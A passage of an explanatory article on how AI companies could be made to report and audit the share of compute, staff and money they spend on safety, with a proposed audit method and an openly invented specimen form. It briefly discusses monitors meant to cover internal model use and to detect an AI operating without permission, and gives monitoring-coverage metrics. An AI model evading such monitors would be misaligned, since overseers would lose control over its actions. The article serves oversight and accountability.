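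Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's, could check figures that nobody publishes. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic's first will be the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business, Faculty. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs, which seems a better arrangement for checking a figure that the company has an interest in reporting as high.

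Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. These are dollar amounts, given without their share of total spending or the companies' current spending on safety. If Anthropic's existing safety compute counts, and costs about $356 million per half-year as estimated earlier, the company would reach $1 billion in about a year and a half without doing anything new.

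The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and give regulators that information on request. Developers of the most powerful models also have to assess risks and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice commit to giving those responsible for managing these risks enough staff, money and compute, but they don't have to publish how much.

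California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report on new models. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. Neither law requires a company to disclose what share of its staff, money or compute goes to safety.

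| Route | Regular? | Who checks it | Resource figures required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary posts | If the company chooses | Nobody, unless invited | None |
| Public Benefit Report | Yes | Nobody, unless invited | None |
| Securities filings | Yes | Accountants and regulators | Total R&D expense, but no safety share |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on the agreement | The evaluators | Whatever the agreement specifies |
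| EU AI Act | For each model | The AI Office | Compute used for training, but no safety share |
| California and New York laws | Partly | State authorities | None |

None of these routes requires companies to report what share of their AI investment goes to safety, so the simplest reform would be to add that figure to a report they already have to make. A regulator would also have to define safety work, or each company would choose the definition that suited it.

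Incident reports don't supply the missing information either. The Next Web points out that under the AI Act, a company has to report an incident only once it knows about it, so a company that looks less carefully may have less to report. Publishing monitoring coverage next to incident numbers would help readers judge whether a year with few reported incidents was safe or just poorly monitored.

### Relabelling and what an auditor could check

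A company can raise its reported safety share without doing any more safety research. Suppose it uses 5% of its R&D compute for safety research and another 5% for training models to follow instructions. If it counts the instruction training as "alignment research", its safety share doubles to 10%. It could also leave a large training run out of the total, or transfer product engineers into a safety department without changing their jobs.

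Some of these changes would be innocent. A reorganisation may make sense for other reasons, and staff may believe that instruction training belongs with safety. An auditor needs to establish only how much of a change in the share came from new work and how much from relabelling existing work, and doesn't need to prove bad faith.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, suggest a useful approach. They propose that independent evaluators test specific claims by a developer, such as that monitors cover every internal use of its models, would detect an AI that was operating without permission, and can be trusted themselves. The evaluation organisation Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. An auditor could treat "6% of R&D compute went to safety" as a claim of the same kind, and check it in five steps:

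- Compare the total in the compute logs with the bills from cloud providers and the capacity of the company's own chips.
- Read the project documents for a random sample of jobs labelled as safety, giving larger jobs a greater chance of selection.
- Sample capability jobs too, because the company may have missed safety work.
- List the teams and projects whose labels changed since the last report, and recalculate the share with their old labels.
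- Compare the reporting period with the weeks before and after it.

A small sample can be enough to detect mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute labelled as safety is really something else, a random sample of 30 jobs has about a 96% chance of including at least one wrong label (1 − 0.9³⁰). Measuring the error precisely would take a larger sample.

The auditor also needs permission to publish the result, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic shows. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, can demand an outside audit of Anthropic's risk reports, but according to The Next Web, the trust hasn't done so. A similar power to demand audits of resource figures would help little if nobody used it.

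### A specimen reporting form

The form below contains invented results for the invented laboratory, whose safety budget doubles while its R&D budget triples. The lower safety share excludes work that serves safety and capabilities about equally, and the higher share includes it.

| Item | Last year | This year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of safety work | Research mainly meant to prevent serious harm | Unchanged |
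| Period | Full year | Full year |
| R&D compute | 75,000 chips | 225,000 chips |
| Safety compute | 3,000 chips | 6,000 chips |
| Mixed compute | 3,000 chips | 9,000 chips |
| Idle or unlabelled compute | 4,500 chips | 9,000 chips |
| Safety share of R&D compute | 4% to 8% | 2.7% to 6.7% |
| Safety staff | 120 of 1,000 FTE (12%) | 240 of 3,000 FTE (8%) |
| Safety spending | $120 million | $240 million |
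| Capability spending | $1.88 billion | $5.76 billion |
| Spending gap | $1.76 billion | $5.52 billion |
| AI-led share of safety research / capability research | 5% / 10% | 15% / 30% |
| Longest time from first internal use to outside evaluation | 40 days | 65 days |
| Agent actions checked before / after they run | 90% / 20% | 100% / 25% |
| Median / longest time to human review | 30 minutes / 9 days | 20 minutes / 7 months |
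| Synthetic attacks that reached a human reviewer | 50% | 57% |
| Work relabelled since last year | Not applicable | None |
| Outside check | None | Auditor sampled 100 jobs |

A company that considers its chip counts too sensitive to publish could give them to the regulator in confidence and publish only the share of compute that goes to safety. It should still publish how much safety compute has grown since the first report, for example by setting that year to 100 and this year to 200. Without that figure, readers who saw the share fall would not learn that safety researchers had twice as many chips as before.
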